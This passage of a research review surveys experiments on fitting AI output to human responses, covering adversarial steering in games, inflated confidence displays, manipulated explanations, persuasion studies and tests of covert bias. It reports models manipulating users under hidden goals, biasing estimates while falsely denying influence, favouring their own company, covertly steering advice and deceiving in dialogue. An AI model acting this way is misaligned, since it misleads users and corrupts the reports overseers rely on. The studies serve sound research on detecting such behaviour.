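Wang and colleagues then trained a small assistant, Gemma-3-4B, with different simulators. In a mathematics tutoring task, an ordinary role-playing simulator raised accuracy from 82.3% to 89.3%, and a calibrated one raised it to 91.5%. With only three runs each, the difference between the two simulators could be due to chance. In a document-editing task, the ordinary simulator lowered the assistant's score for similarity to the intended text from 32.2 to 26.1, while the calibrated one raised it to 34.6. One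 explanation they offer for such failures is that an uncalibrated simulator too readily accepts bad edits, so the assistant learns to make edits the simulator will accept instead of improving the document.

They describe calibration as matching the simulator to human behaviour, but the example conversations in the experiments came from a larger language model, Qwen3-235B, that knew the correct answers. Zhou and colleagues had given that model a score of 71.1 for playing the customer on τ-bench, so it was an imperfect substitute for a person there. The mathematics test also used a simulated student. The results show that copying a better-informed simulator can help, but they do not show that the calibrated simulator behaves more like people.

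Collecting enough human conversations to calibrate and test every simulator would be expensive. Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing agents with simulators first, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the agents rank in the same order. They also recommend using different human conversations to improve a simulator and to test it, because a simulator that had memorized its examples would appear realistic if it were tested on them.

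## Experiments in which AI output was fitted to human responses

A response model can predict recorded behaviour well and still fail once a system optimizes against it. Several research groups have tested this on people rather than simulated users. They record how one set of people responds to a range of outputs, fit a response model to the records, search for the output the model predicts will work best, and try it on new people.

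### Steering choices in simple games

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, followed these steps in three games. In one, a player repeatedly chose between two squares and saw a smiling face, worth one cent, if the choice had earned a reward. Before each choice, a program decided which squares would pay. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the game, but its objective was to make the player choose one square, the target, as often as possible.

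The researchers trained a neural network to predict each player's next choice, using records of 484 people playing an earlier version of the game. They then used reinforcement learning to train the program against this network, because training it on people would have taken far too long. When 157 new players faced the program, they chose the target 70% of the time, although both squares carried the same number of rewards.

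In simulated games, the program placed rewards on the target when the player was likely to choose it, and used up the other square's rewards when the player was unlikely to look there. Some simulated players tried the other square, got nothing and went straight back to the target. The program learned to put a reward on the other square just after they had left it. Like the prosecutor who chose which investigation to run, it reported every result truthfully but misled players by controlling which results they saw.

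These tactics depended on the details of the response model. The program trained on the network that imitated people got that network to choose the target 76% of the time, while a program trained against a standard learning algorithm got it to do so only 58% of the time.

In the second game, players pressed a key when a common signal appeared and held back when a rare one did. When a trained program chose the timing of the rare signals, 139 players made 11.7 errors on average over 350 rounds, compared with 9.5 when the timing was random. In the third, the player invested money with a program that decided how much to pay back. A program trained to keep as much as possible repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. A program trained with the same method and response model, but to even out the two sides' earnings, produced a smaller gap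 between them.

### Adjusting a stated confidence

In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) used the procedure to help people use advice better. Participants answered two-choice questions about which period a painting came from, which American city a photograph showed, whether an online comment was sarcastic, and whether someone had a high or low income. They marked an answer and their confidence on a sliding scale, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and could then move their mark.

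The "AI" was the average answer of earlier participants. Its confidence was roughly calibrated, so answers it gave with 70% confidence were right about 70% of the time. The researchers told participants that the advice was about 80% accurate, but they changed their answers only about half the time.

From the responses of 246 people, the researchers fitted a response model with two parts. One predicts whether a person will react to the advice at all, and the other predicts how far a person who reacts will move. They then looked for the best rule for converting the honest confidence into a displayed one. The rule works on the logarithm of the odds:

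displayed log-odds = α × honest log-odds + β

If α and β are both 1, for example, an honest confidence of 60% appears as 80%, and 90% appears as 96%. The rule never changes which answer the AI recommends.

For the test, the researchers recruited 50 new Americans for each task and randomly showed them either the honest or the adjusted confidence. The adjustment improved final accuracy in nearly all the tasks. They then tried the same rule on British participants, 50 per task. It raised accuracy by 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 for cities, or 5.2 overall. The figures from the first round of data collection suggest why paintings gained more:

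| Task | People alone | People after honest advice | Advice alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 63.7% | 75.5% | 90.1% |
| Cities | 70.7% | 77.1% | 87.5% |
| Sarcasm | 72.7% | 76.1% | 78.1% |
| Income | 70.1% | 73.6% | 78.1% |

People who received honest advice on paintings were almost 15 points less accurate than they would have been if they had copied the AI. On sarcasm the gap was only 2 points, so trusting the AI more could not have improved their accuracy much.

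### Altering explanations for good and bad ends

Later work focused on the reasons that accompany a recommendation rather than on a single number. *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li and Yin, 2024) studied explanations that show how much each feature of a case, such as a person's age or occupation, contributed to the AI's recommendation. Participants judged incomes, the risk that a defendant would reoffend, and whether short texts were biased or toxic. For each task, Li and Yin trained a response model on the decisions of 42 to 80 people. These models predicted 65 to 79% of decisions correctly.

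Li and Yin then searched for the explanation most likely to produce a chosen decision. The search started from random numbers and did not use the AI model. The only constraint was that the contributions, on balance, still had to support the AI's recommendation. The resulting explanation looked like an account of the AI's reasoning but contained almost no information about it.

In the first test, the altered explanations pushed participants toward discriminatory decisions, such as rating men as high earners and women as low earners, or predicting that Black defendants would reoffend and white defendants would not. In each task, 65 to 92 people saw the altered explanations, while others saw the same recommendations with explanations from two standard methods, LIME and SHAP. In three tasks, the altered explanations made decisions significantly less fair on at least one of two fairness measures.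 In the toxicity task, the difference was only marginally significant.

In the second test, the target was the decision most likely to be correct according to a separate method that combines human and AI judgments. These explanations significantly improved participants' accuracy for income, reoffending and bias. They made no clear difference for toxicity, where participants with standard explanations were already right more than 80% of the time. Li and Yin recruited these participants separately, so the comparison is somewhat weaker than one from a single randomized trial.

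Participants seem not to have noticed anything wrong. They rated the altered explanations about as transparent, useful and trustworthy as the standard ones, whether the purpose was good or bad. But each person saw only one kind of explanation, so they couldn't compare the two. The ratings also don't show whether participants would have called the explanations genuine if asked directly.

### Training a language model on people's decisions

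In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (October 2026) trained a language model to write hints that help people tell human writing from AI writing. Each hint was a short list of things to look for in a Reddit post. Half the posts were genuine, and a language model had written the other half from summaries of the genuine ones.

The researchers collected 21,263 decisions from 2,452 volunteers, who saw hints written by leading commercial models. The volunteers were right 51.3% of the time, barely better than guessing. The researchers then fitted a response model to these decisions and used it to train Qwen 3.6, an open model. Qwen's hints received a higher reward when the response model predicted that a reader would decide correctly.

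In the final experiment, 1,277 new people made 14,789 decisions with one of six kinds of hint or with none. Accuracy was 63.8% with the new hints, 55.2% with the best of the other five kinds, and 50.2% with no hints. The hints that reached 55.2% came from the same training procedure, except that a language model made all 21,263 decisions in place of people. That language model was right 76.4% of the time with the original hints, so it was a poor guide to what people needed.

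Hints from a model trained on human preferences did no better. People chose them over a commercial model's hints in 62% of comparisons, but readers who used the preferred hints could not spot AI writing more than half the time.

Most of the improvement came from AI-written posts. The untrained model's hints tended to point out signs of human writing even in these posts. After training, 81% of the hints for AI-written posts pointed to signs of AI, compared with less than 40% for every other kind of hint. How a hint describes the evidence can matter as much as which evidence it picks. For example, a hint can describe the words "pumped but pretty nervous" as informal emotional language, which suggests a person, or as a neatly balanced contrast, which suggests a machine.

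Such a hint can therefore imply a verdict without stating it. Shu and colleagues avoided explicit verdicts because they wanted readers to decide for themselves, but the reward favoured whatever wording led readers to the right answer. Readers could see a hint while deciding, so the experiment doesn't show whether they learned anything they could use without one. The method also worked on a second task, deciding which party a speech in the US Congress came from, where accuracy was 61.7% with hints and 50.7% without. The researchers collected 11,615 new decisions and trained a new model for that task, so the result shows that the procedure can be repeated, but not that hints made for one task work on another.

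### How much of the predicted gain survives

In the final experiment, Shu and colleagues also compared their response model's predictions with what people did. The figures below are raw averages, so they differ slightly from the adjusted ones above.

| How the hints were trained | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Against this response model | 71.2% | 63.7% |
| Against simulated human decisions | 55.1% | 55.1% |
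| To help the AI itself answer correctly | 48.4% | 54.7% |
| On human preferences | 51.4% | 54.3% |

The response model was too optimistic only about the hints that had been optimized against it. Training selects hints with high predicted scores, and some of those scores are high because the prediction is wrong. About a third of the predicted improvement over guessing disappeared in tests with people, either for this reason or because the hints were unlike those in the original data. The same thing happened in the game with two squares, where the response model made the program's target choice 76% of the time and people made it 70% of the time. Dezfouli and colleagues note that the people who supplied the data may also have differed from those who took the test.

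A developer who reported only the predicted score would therefore exaggerate the benefit. But even with fairly crude response models, most of the predicted effect still appeared in people's actual responses in both experiments, so a system can change the average response without modeling each person accurately.

### Whether better decisions justify overstated confidence

The argument for overstating the AI's confidence is that participants gave good advice too little weight, and displaying a higher confidence figure can correct for that. Vodrahalli and colleagues suggest thinking of the adjustment as a nudge, but they agree that it can mislead users and say their method is not yet suitable for practical use.

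Neither their experiment nor the other three included people who knew about the adjustment. Theirs also assumed that people respond in the same way throughout. The gain would vanish if users learned the exact rule. Someone who knew only that the numbers were inflated would have to guess how much to subtract, and might trust the advice less than if it had been honest. Participants also received no feedback on individual questions, which is how people would normally find out that answers given with 80% confidence are right only 60% of the time.

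An honest remedy might also have worked. The researchers told participants how accurate the AI was but not how accurate people were without it. Telling them that people get 64% of the paintings right on their own and the AI gets 90% might have persuaded many to rely on it more. The developer could also tell users plainly to follow the AI's advice.

The gain also depends on how accurate the advice is. In simulations, the adjustment raised final accuracy by 3.1 points when the advice was 85% accurate, by 1.9 at 79% and by only 0.7 at 75%. In all four real tasks, the advice was more accurate than the average person. The same rule could harm an expert who is usually right when the AI is wrong, because it inflates confidence in wrong answers as well as right ones. The British test used new people but the same tasks, so it doesn't settle whether this would happen.

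Adjusting the displayed confidence to improve one decision can also make another worse. Suppose a wrong answer means a loss of 4 units, and a second opinion, which catches every error, means a loss of 1. At an accurate confidence of 60%, the expected loss without a second opinion is 1.6 units (40% of 4), so the user is better off getting one. If the display shows 80%, the expected loss appears to be only 0.8 units, so the user skips the second opinion and loses 0.6 units more on average.

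### Retraining on decisions the system has influenced

The researchers in these experiments knew the correct answers, but a company often doesn't and may train its system to imitate experts. Once the experts use the system, their decisions reflect its advice, and the company trains the next version on those decisions.

*A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (2024) studies this loop in a laboratory experiment with the knapsack problem, in which a person chooses the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit. The researchers can calculate the best solution exactly, but the AI model learns only from the items that people select. Participants solve the problems either alone or with recommendations of differing quality, so the researchers can measure how the quality of a recommendation affects the quality of the decisions that the next model will imitate.

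An invented example shows why that relationship matters. Let q be the value of the AI's recommended set as a percentage of the best possible, and suppose people who see the recommendation reach 45 + q/2. If the first model scores 80, people reach 85. A model that imitates them perfectly then scores 85, people who see its recommendation reach 87.5, and repeating the process raises scores toward 90. But if the first model scores 96, people reach only 93, then 91.5 with the next model, and scores fall toward 90.

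At 90 the model is performatively stable, meaning that retraining no longer changes it. The company sees that its model agrees with the experts and has no sign that a tenth of the value is missing. If people followed good recommendations more closely and corrected bad ones more often, the loop would settle at a higher value.

### How far conversations move people

Other experiments instruct a language model to influence someone without first fitting it to human responses. The model relies on what it learned about people in training. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 233 people consider imaginary purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or emotional problems, such as a conflict with a friend. Each case had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, talked to a version of GPT-4o for at least ten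 turns, and rated them again.

One version of the AI tried to help participants, while another had a hidden goal of promoting a particular harmful option and received 100 imaginary points for success. Both had the participant's personality test scores. With the hidden-goal version, participants switched to a harmful option in about 61% of financial cases and 42% of emotional ones. With the helpful version, they did so in 13% of emotional cases and either 28% or 36% of financial ones, as the paper gives both figures. A third version, which had the hidden goal and a list of known manipulation tactics, was no more effective than the version with only the goal.

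Most participants found the manipulative versions helpful. In open comments on the financial cases, 13% of those who used the version with only a hidden goal mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 29% of those who used the version with listed tactics. But the products had no brand names and nobody spent any money, so participants had little reason to resist or check what the AI told them.

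*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence, comparing AI with people in 18,978 conversations. The researchers told the AI to provide information, which earlier experiments had found to be the most persuasive strategy, so in a sense its output had already been fitted to human responses. People agreed with the position the AI argued for about 13 points more, on a 100-point scale, after talking to it about a British policy than after a chat about something non-political. Elite debaters, who had helped choose the topics and prepared for about eight hours, raised agreement by 8.3 points.

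The AI's advantage seems to come from the number of claims it makes. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to messages of about 50 words at human writing speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people mostly could not tell which claims were false. Rewarding an AI system for persuasion would therefore encourage it to make more claims but do little to encourage accuracy checks.

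In a separate experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised donations by 21 pence on average, while talking to a professional canvasser raised them by 7 pence.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary use. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 people, who spent four weeks getting used to it through weekly tasks such as planning trips. For the next eight weeks, participants chose their own topics. One group's chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other groups used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end one of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly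 argued against their view.

The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, these effects correspond to about 1 and 21 percentage points respectively, and the smaller effect could easily be due to chance.

Advice has even less effect in some settings. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity. Those who first talked to ChatGPT offered £25.8 on average, those who talked to another person £28.3, and those who got no advice £30.4. None of the differences was statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. Compared with no advice, the results are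 compatible with ChatGPT changing the average offer by anything from a fall of about £10 to a rise of about £1. Participants rated ChatGPT as much more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, so such ratings are a poor measure of influence.

### What separates large effects from small ones

The experiments differ in more than the skill of the persuader:

| Experiment | Did the subject come up? | Direction of the AI's influence | Time of measurement | Effect |
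|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabour and colleagues, emotional cases | Always | Towards a harmful option | At once | 42% switched to harmful options, against 13% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, policies | Always | Towards an assigned position | At once | About 13 points on a 100-point scale |
| Velez and colleagues, open | Always | Against the user's view | At once | 0.36 standard deviations |
| Velez and colleagues, covert | For 60% of users | Against the user's view | After eight weeks | 0.034 standard deviations |
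| Maier and colleagues | Always | None assigned | At once | None detected |

Limited exposure partly explains why the covert effect was smaller. In the covert group, basic income never came up for 40% of users, and for the rest it usually came up in only a few conversations. Even if the whole effect came from the other 60%, it would average only about 0.057 standard deviations among them, less than a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. Passing remarks evidently have a much smaller effect than a conversation devoted to the subject.

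During the first four weeks of the same experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which either favoured social media or gave a balanced view. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, of which 0.101 remained three weeks later. Participants did not know that the chatbot was taking a side, so secrecy alone does not explain the weak result for basic income.

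Timing also exaggerates the contrast, because researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, before it could fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. After about four and a half months, they could no longer detect any effect on a new donation decision. If the effect of the open conversation about basic income faded by the same proportion as the effect on attitudes, it would drop from 0.36 to about 0.05 standard deviations. Repeated conversations might keep an opinion from drifting back, but the weekly surveys during the covert campaign showed no clear build-up of its effect.

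In the lottery experiment, the AI was not instructed to raise or lower donations. When Maier and colleagues asked ChatGPT directly how to split the money, it gave everything to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation it suggested an average of £36.7, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.9, and it usually endorsed what the person already planned to do. An adviser that adapts to each user does not push the group in one direction, so the average hardly changes. We can therefore infer little from this null result about a system with its own objective. Such a system can still influence people when real money is at stake, as the donations to Save the Children showed, although giving up part of £1 is easier than giving up part of £97.

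When everyone is shown advice that points in a particular direction, people tend to follow it part of the way. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 South Korean employees to divide an imaginary pension among eleven investments, with a bonus for good performance. Each then saw one of two AI recommendations, one riskier than the other, and could revise the choice. The two groups' final portfolios differed by about 37% as much as the recommendations did. Four-fifths of participants changed their portfolios, moving about half as far as the AI suggested. A short explanation had no detectable effect. The researchers had not optimized it against anyone's responses, unlike the hints that helped people recognise AI writing.

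In the eight-week experiment, the main obstacle to shifting opinion was that the subject often did not come up. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had encountered basic income. Velez and colleagues then added economic news to every user's daily digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, and the share rose to 60% in the remaining three weeks. Users mostly choose what to discuss with a chatbot, but the company that runs it also controls the page where they make that choice.

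## Tests of how language models frame their advice

Most people who ask a chatbot for advice are using a model that, unlike the systems in the persuasion experiments, has not been told to steer them or defend a position. It might still choose its words or numbers for their effect on the user.

A single answer seldom reveals bias. If a model puts the chance of a market crash at 45%, nobody can prove that an unbiased answer would have been 50%. Researchers therefore use matched prompts. They ask the same question many times, varying one detail that shouldn't affect the answer, and check whether the answers change.

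### A bet on the number of giraffe spots

In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities that nobody can look up, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. In some prompts, the user mentioned a bet with a friend that would send a donation to a good cause if the estimate was above a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. Other prompts swapped the causes. Every prompt asked for the most accurate estimate. The threshold was the median of the model's own answers without the bet, so a model that ignored the bet would give an estimate that favored the good cause about half the time.

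The researchers collected 1,800 answers per model across nine such questions and calculated

bias = 2 × (share of answers on the good side − 0.5)

which is 0 for a model that ignores the bet and 1 for a model that always lands on the good side. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 0.8, which means that roughly 90% of their answers fell on the good side. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 0.16, the lowest of the leading models, with 58% on the good side.

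The number of giraffe spots matters morally in this test only because of what the user will do after reading it, so this test comes closer than the others in this section to optimizing over a human reaction. But the model doesn't have to predict the reaction, because the prompt states it.

Many of these models write out their reasoning before they answer. In one run, the good cause required an estimate below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 first calculated 54 million, then revised this to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million, while repeatedly stating that it was giving its honest estimate. In another run, Qwen3.6, an open model from Alibaba, wrote in its reasoning that it should aim above the threshold to support the good cause.

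Betley and colleagues call it covert value leakage when a model's values influence its answer against the user's wishes, and a user who took the model's statements at face value would think the answer unbiased. They use "values" to mean general preferences, such as a preference for outcomes that are good for the world, and they infer these from the model's answers in the tests.

Researchers can estimate how many answers were biased, but not which ones. Suppose 90 out of 100 answers land on the good side. Unbiased answers split evenly, so the 10 on the bad side should be matched by about 10 unbiased answers on the good side, and the other 80 are biased. Suppose also that 70 of the 90 come with reasoning that denies any influence from the bet. Even if all 10 unbiased answers are among those 70, at least 60 biased answers came with a false denial.

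By this method, false denials accounted for a large share of the bias in Claude models. Qwen3.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro admitted much of their bias, but they did so in their reasoning. The final answers of all the models rarely mentioned the bias. For closed models, the researchers usually saw only summaries of the reasoning. When they examined Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning, they found that the model almost always denied being influenced and never admitted it.

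Most models reasoned for longer when their first estimate fell on the bad side. Claude Opus 4.8 finished on the good side in 92% of runs that started there and 48% of runs that started on the bad side. This pattern suggests how the bias could arise without a deliberate lie, much as a scientist who rechecks only unwelcome results can end up with biased findings even if every check is sincere.

The bias persisted when the researchers named UNICEF instead of "some good cause". It was at or near its highest when the only consequence was that the user and the friend would have to run 200 metres naked. In another version, the estimate decided whether the user or the friend would pick a charity, and Claude models still favoured the user, though less strongly. So part of the effect may come from favouring the user rather than from concern for good causes.

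These tests used the models without the long instructions that companies add to their chat products. Adding Anthropic's published instructions for its Claude app cut the bias by more than half in Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, so the main figures probably overstate the bias that users of the app would see. The instructions did not consistently make the remaining bias easier to detect.

### Investments, job offers and random choices

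Betley and colleagues also used questions closer to ordinary requests. In one, a user considering an investment in an AI company asks how likely the "AI bubble" is to pop within five years. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic than when it was one of five others. GPT models did not favour OpenAI in this way, and Gemini's answers were slightly less favourable to Google than to its rivals.

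A model could reasonably interpret this question as partly about the named company, so the researchers ran another test. In it, the user shares a tweet doubting that language models will lead to artificial general intelligence and asks for the chance that any company will achieve it with language models. The prompts differed only in the company tagged at the end of the tweet. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 still gave higher chances when the tweet tagged Anthropic.

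In the third test, the user has an interesting job at one company and a better-paid but duller offer from another, and asks only for research papers about whether interesting work matters. When the offer came from Anthropic, 50% of Claude Fable 5's answers cited a paper arguing that employees can reshape dull jobs, compared with 15% when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. Its summaries of the paper also favoured the new job more when that job was at Anthropic, averaging 60 rather than 53 on a scale where 100 means strong support for leaving. Selecting true information can be enough to tilt a decision, as with the prosecutor who chose the investigation.

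Most models mentioned a possible bias in fewer than 1% of these answers. Claude Fable 5 did so in 55% of its answers when Anthropic had made the offer, and in 6% when Anthropic was the current employer. Mentioning a conflict of interest helps, but the user still doesn't learn that the list of papers would have been different for another company.

GPT models look less biased than Claude models in these tests, but they showed a clear bias in another. In that test, friends who couldn't agree on a weekend activity asked the model to choose between two at random. GPT-5.5's earlier ratings of the activities had a correlation of 0.82 with how often it picked them. When the researchers gave it a clock whose digits could serve as random numbers, the correlation was still 0.53, because the model often read the clock before deciding which digits meant which activity. With a coin-flipping tool, the correlation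 fell to 0.14. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no bias in this test at their highest reasoning setting.

Betley and colleagues warn against using the results to rank companies. They developed most of the tests by trying them on Claude, so the tests are more likely to detect Claude's biases. A model may also score low because it has only a weak preference about the outcome, not because it keeps its preferences out of its answers. They describe the bias towards a model's own company as small.

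### A game with a known bias

Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave eight models an explicit reason to exaggerate. The models played the sender in the cheap-talk game described earlier, where the sender knows a number between 0 and 1 and scores best if the listener acts on a number that is higher by a fixed amount, called the bias. The researchers collected 39,569 messages.

The models reported the true number plus their bias, with few exceptions when the bias was small. For example, when the true number was 0.40 and the bias was 0.12, a typical message was 0.52. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the reports were within 0.002 of the sum of the true number and the bias. A third of the prompts in this group told the model that honest communication was important, so nearly all of those must have produced exaggerated reports too.

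The exaggeration did not help the models, because the listener was a statistical formula fitted to each model's messages. The formula subtracted the bias and acted on 0.40, which left the sender with a loss of 0.12², or 0.0144. A listener who believed the message would have acted on 0.52, the best value for the sender, and the sender's loss would have been zero.

The prompt includes the true number, the bias, and the sender's goal, which is for the listener to act on the sum of the two. A model could therefore write 0.52 just by naming the action it had been told to aim for, without considering how anyone would react, so this answer doesn't show that the models assumed a trusting listener.

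In theory, a sender facing a listener who also reasons strategically should report only which interval contains the number. None of the eight models Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested adopted this strategy without a hint. When told how many intervals the most informative version of the strategy has, the four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, stated a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model and the bias. The other four almost never did.

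This doesn't show that the models were holding back out of honesty. Against the fitted listener, reporting intervals would have raised the sender's loss from 0.0144 to 0.0496 at a bias of 0.12, so the models had no reason to report them. It also doesn't show that all the reasoning models could work out the strategy. When the researchers gave them an impossible number of intervals, Gemini 3.5 Flash overrode the instruction and stated an interval from the correct solution in 9 to 35% of its messages. The others did so in at most 2%, so they may have been reproducing a formula from their training data.

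The choice of listener also affected the study itself. The original formula parsed "Interval 7" as the number 7, so it treated some of GPT-5.5's most precise messages as nearly meaningless. The researchers found the error by checking the text of the messages.

*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, by Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), used another language model as the listener. In one of its four tasks, a model plays a seller who wants a buyer to visit a house. After each message, the researchers measure how far the simulated buyer's beliefs about the house are from the truth. This measure would count a seller as deceptive for making a small house seem large, even if nothing the seller said was strictly false, but would not count an adviser as deceptive for saying 140 to bring a doubtful listener to the true value of 100.

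Across eight models, about 26% of messages were deceptive, even though the models were not told to deceive. Abdulhai and colleagues found that their measure of deception matched human judgments better than the older measures they tried. But the simulated listener was not told to be suspicious, and a real house buyer might discount a seller's enthusiasm.

### Advice on contested questions

*Advising or Convincing?* (Pradhan, Fore and colleagues, 2026) studies the many questions people bring to chatbots that have no correct answer. It first established which side each of six models takes on 220 questions about public policy, moral dilemmas, etiquette, software choices and how far to trust AI. Each model had to choose between two opposing positions six times per question. The side it favoured counted as its position, which describes how it answers and not what it believes.

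The researchers then put the same questions to the models in new conversations, in three ways. In the first, they asked for the strongest argument for one side. In the second, someone else had asked the user the question, and the user leaned towards one side and wanted help thinking it through. The third was the same except that the decision was the user's own. Each version covered both sides. Two other language models scored the replies from −4 to +4, where a positive score meant support for the adviser's own position.

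Each question then has two scores, one for a user who leans towards the model's side (A) and one for a user who leans against it (B). They give two coordinates:

own influence = (A + B) / 2

ask influence = (A − B) / 2

If a model scores +3 with the first user and −1 with the second, its own influence is 1 and its ask influence is 2. A model that fully supports whatever the user thinks scores +4 and −4, so its own influence is 0 and its ask influence is 4. A model that gives both users the same firm verdict scores +4 with each, so its own influence is 4 and its ask influence is 0.

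When the task was to argue for a given side, all six models did so almost perfectly, with an average ask influence of 3.87. They could evidently set their own positions aside. Their replies differed much more when the user wanted help thinking through a question from someone else. On public policy, the results were:

| Model | Own influence | Ask influence | Replies without a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
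| Grok 4.6 | 1.52 | 1.41 | 3% |
| Ministral 14B | 0.30 | 3.04 | 25% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.25 | 2.84 | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.19 | 2.75 | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 89% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.04 | 0.64 | 88% |

Ministral, Qwen and GPT mostly supported the user's view, while Grok pushed its own view much more. Claude Sonnet and Muse usually reached no verdict, but when forced to choose, Muse took a strong position on 73% of the policy questions and Claude Sonnet on only 4%. All six models pushed their own views harder on moral questions than on policy ones.

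Across all five subjects, 46% of replies criticized the user's position one-sidedly when the user leaned against the model's side, compared with 16% when the user leaned towards it. In 85% of the critical replies, the model stated no view of its own. Claude Sonnet disclosed a view in 42% of its critical replies, Grok in 1% and Muse in none. These figures come from the version in which someone else had asked the question. Models stated a view of their own in 8% of all replies in that version, and in 15% when the user faced the decision personally.

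The term "covert" fits some of these replies better than others. Grok's replies about cancelling student debt all began with "No", whichever way the user leaned. They count as undisclosed because Grok did not present the verdict as its opinion, but the verdict was obvious. Claude Sonnet's replies about whether a small team should keep its code in one repository or several were subtler. It told a user who preferred several that this view "deserves more scrutiny than it might be getting", and told one who preferred a single repository that this was a good starting point. Both replies favoured a single repository while looking like neutral help.

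The gap between 46% and 16% could also arise without any attempt to steer users. If the arguments on one side are stronger, a model may choose that side when forced to pick one, and criticize the other side more even when it assesses the question fairly. The model should still tell the user which side it favors.

Three of the models were open, so Pradhan and colleagues could examine their activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict from these numbers whether the user's stated side matched the model's. Ministral followed users' political leanings so closely that its replies revealed little about its own position, but the probe still identified that position with 88% accuracy, against a baseline of 53%.

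The researchers then changed the activations to push each model away from its own side. When the user wanted help with someone else's question, Qwen's average score went from +1.29 to −1.76. Ministral's replies also reversed, while Muse's barely changed. A push of the same size in a random direction had little effect. The full-strength push garbled about half of Ministral's replies, but a push half as strong left 96% readable and shifted them in the same direction.

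The same intervention changed almost nothing when the models were told which side to argue. A signal of agreement or disagreement with the user therefore seems to shape the advice of at least two models, but not the arguments they are assigned to make. The signal is about the model's opinion of the user's position, and is not evidence that the model is predicting what the user will do next.

### How well models predict what users will do

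A model that chooses its words strategically has to predict, at least roughly, how people will act on them. In *Words or Deeds?*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested this ability using records of games played by 42 Chinese university students. Each student had played six rounds against each of five AI agents, all versions of GPT-4o with different personalities. In every round, both players could talk before choosing to cooperate or defect. Mutual cooperation earned each player 2 points, and mutual defection earned nothing. If only one player defected, the defector earned 3 points and the cooperator earned nothing. Students therefore had a reason to promise cooperation and then defect.

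Eight open models later predicted the students' choices. Given earlier choices, they rated a random cooperative round as more likely to be cooperative than a random defection 80% of the time (guessing would give 50%). Adding the conversations did not help. In rounds where students had announced a choice, the conversation raised accuracy from 76% to 95% when they kept their word but lowered it from 65% to 17% when they broke it. Overall accuracy rose only from 73% to 74%, which hid both effects.

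The models gave too much weight to announcements. When students announced a choice they had not yet made in that game, they followed through 40% of the time. The models estimated the chance of this at 13% without the conversation and 69% with it.

The models' predictions barely depended on the agent. Students cooperated in 70.6% of rounds with an agent designed to be agreeable and 54.5% with one designed to be extraverted, but the models predicted 64.5% and 63.1%. This is the weakness that matters most for strategic framing, because a response model must predict how people's behaviour changes with what the system does. The models were fairly small, however, and ran with reasoning switched off. Zhang and colleagues also cite a study in which GPT-5 predicted choices in three one-off games more accurately, on average, than human forecasters did.

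The researchers easily corrected part of the weakness by adding a record of what each student had said and then done in earlier rounds. The prediction fell from 69% to 40%, which matched the students' behaviour. A company with records of its users could make the same correction. The experiments with adjusted confidence and AI-written hints also showed that even crude response models can be good enough to change people's average behaviour.

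### Bias, habit or strategy

At least three explanations fit these results. The first is biased reasoning, in which a preference distorts the model's calculations without any plan to influence the listener. Betley and colleagues suggest that a model may be aiming for accuracy and be unable to detect that it is failing. The second is trained style, in which the model repeats a habit from training, such as challenging whatever the user thinks. The third is anticipation, the only one that involves a response model, in which the model chooses an answer because of what the listener will do with it.

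Advice can also shift when nothing is at stake for the model. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave seven models decisions in areas such as health and finance. They described the same odds in two ways, for example as a 60% chance of success or a 40% chance of not succeeding. The recommendation changed between "yes", "no" and "uncertain" in 32.4% of cases, but switched between "yes" and "no" in only 0.6%. Converting the odds to a standard form before asking removed most of the effect. A difference between matched prompts is therefore weak evidence of strategic advice unless it consistently favours one outcome.

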